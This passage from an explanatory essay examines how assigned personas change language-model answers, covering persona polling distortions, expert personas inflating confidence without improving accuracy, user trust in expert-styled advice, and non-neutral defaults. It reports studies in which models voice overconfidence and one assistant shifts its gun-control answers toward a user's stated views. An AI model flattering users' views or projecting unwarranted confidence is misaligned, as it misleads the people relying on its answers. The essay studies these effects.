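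Wali and Tayyab also tried several remedies, but none fixed both the direction and the size of the change. The remedy closest to using several lenses was showing each persona other personas' responses before it answered. In GPT-5.1, this cut the number of questions on which hostility moved the wrong way from four of the five to one. In Gemini, it increased an already exaggerated change from 6.5 to 18 times the size of the voters' change. When Gemini reasoned step by step, the direction was right on every question, which is some evidence against the worry about longer traces, but the change was still 5.7 times too large.

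Users might hope that two opposing lenses would cancel out. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, provide figures that can test this. Six small open models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half of the tweets used persuasion techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear:

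| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical social media user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas were both more willing than the typical user to endorse tweets with persuasion techniques. Their scores average 2.92, well above the typical user's 2.10, so averaging them doesn't recover the answer without a political lens. It isn't clear which score is more reasonable, and the typical user is a persona too. The right-leaning persona may also have responded more to the politics of these tweets than to their techniques. The personas differed less on news articles.

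Opposing lenses can still help a user find claims to check. If the two answers about the congestion charge differ on whether shops lost customers, the user knows to look for sales figures. Averaging the two recommendations would hide that disagreement.

### An expert's confidence without an expert's accuracy

A persona can make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. Xu and colleagues gave three models science questions in groups of ten. The models estimated how many they would get right and answered the questions in a separate request. Each model did this with no persona, as an expert in the subject, as a layperson and as a randomly chosen person.

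To measure the persona's effect, let $C_p$ be the estimated score with persona $p$ and $A_p$ the actual score, with $C_0$ and $A_0$ for no persona. The effect on overconfidence is

$$(C_p - A_p) - (C_0 - A_0).$$

Suppose a model with no persona predicts it will get 7 answers right and gets 6. With an expert persona, it predicts 9 and still gets 6. The persona has increased the model's overconfidence by $(9 - 6) - (7 - 6) = 2$ questions.

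In all three models, the expert persona raised the confidence estimate and the layperson persona lowered it, while accuracy stayed about the same. The low estimate might be realistic for an actual layperson, but the model is the one answering. A user who asks for a persona's confidence therefore learns how sure such a person might be, which is little help in deciding whether to believe the answer.

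The results for race, gender and age were less consistent. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied between groups, while the other two models underestimated their scores for every group. The paper's descriptions of some groups conflict. For example, it describes the Asian persona as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another.

Xu and colleagues recommend asking for confidence separately from the answer. They measured the benefit with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

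$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert A_b - C_b \rvert,$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, average accuracy $A_b$ and average confidence $C_b$. The paper says that asking separately cut GPT-4o's average error by 58% compared with asking for both at once. The nine errors it lists for GPT-4o give a smaller fall, from 23.2 to 13.2 percentage points, or 43%.

Xu and colleagues found persona effects while using this method, so it can't be a complete remedy. A user could ask for the estimate without the persona, but the default assistant is also a poor judge of its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user had proposed them, but up to 60% confidence when the assistant had.

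### Do people trust an assigned expert more?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may lead users to overestimate a model's reliability. Experiments support this concern more strongly for an expert's manner than for an expert's title.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, had 285 American adults rate advice in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. The facts, numbers, recommendation and main reasoning were the same in every version. The planner's style got better ratings than the AI style on nine of ten questions, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. Participants who saw no label saying where the advice came from still preferred the planner's style on eight questions.

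The differences in trust and reliance were about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the planner's style would be higher than one of the AI style about 57% of the time. This effect is small, but it appeared even though the substance of the advice was the same. A persona that changes only the wording could therefore make people trust an answer more without making it more accurate. However, the planner's style also differed in how it presented the reasoning, so readers may have had a good reason to prefer it.

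A title alone had less effect in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026). Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg told 1,502 American adults that health advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, average credibility was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The two AI scores didn't differ significantly, even though the AI nurse was also described as specially trained on medical data, which is more than a persona prompt provides.

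The title may matter more to some people than to others. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent. The correlation was only 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's ratings.

Readers can also notice some bad answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI", but the label had no clear effect on trust in inaccurate answers. *But it sounded confident* found that people trusted inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot much less than accurate advice. These results count against the claim in *Why we believe chatbots* that trust depends more on an answer's polish than on its accuracy, at least for errors that a layperson can spot.

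Confident wording could still mislead people about less obvious errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to benchmark questions were wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the wording of uncertainty in an explanation changes how confident readers are in the answer. It proposes matching the wording to the model's own confidence. An instruction to sound like an expert could easily undermine that match.

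A viewpoint can also make people trust a model less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models that seem politically biased persuade people less.

In most of these experiments, readers judged advice that someone else had prepared. A user who types "You are a cardiologist" knows that no cardiologist is involved. Users are probably more likely to trust an answer too much when a company puts the role in a system prompt and they see only the confident, professional answer.

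### The default answer has a viewpoint too

Defenders of lenses can object that an answer without one isn't neutral either. The default assistant persona has its own habits and preferences, and naming a viewpoint at least makes the slant visible.

There is good evidence that models aren't neutral by default. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Without a persona, Mistral Large's political position shifted with the language of the questions, so at most one of those positions can be neutral. Yeste and colleagues also cite a comparison of 14 models whose descriptions of Abascal were markedly negative, while those of Sánchez were neutral to positive. This shows that a model's descriptions can favour one politician even without a persona, though it doesn't prove bias, since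 a fair description of two politicians can also favour one of them.

Even without an assigned persona, an answer can take on the user's viewpoint. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their views on abortion and then asked about gun control. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), Grok's answers averaged 3.08 for strongly pro-life users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. The other systems did not show this pattern. A user who deletes "from a conservative point of view" from a prompt may therefore still get a conservative answer because of something they wrote earlier. The test made users' views unusually clear, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

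The objection is right about the baseline. Comparing an answer with one given without a lens shows what the lens changed, but not which version is better. Distortion should still be judged against the evidence, not the default. If GPT-3.5 answers a chemistry question correctly without a persona but gets it wrong when told to answer as a religious person, the persona has made the answer worse, whatever the default's political leanings.

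The same test can show that the default answer is the distorted one. This happens if the default answer is that all drivers would benefit from the congestion charge, while the answer given with an economics lens includes the report's finding of losses for poorer commuters.
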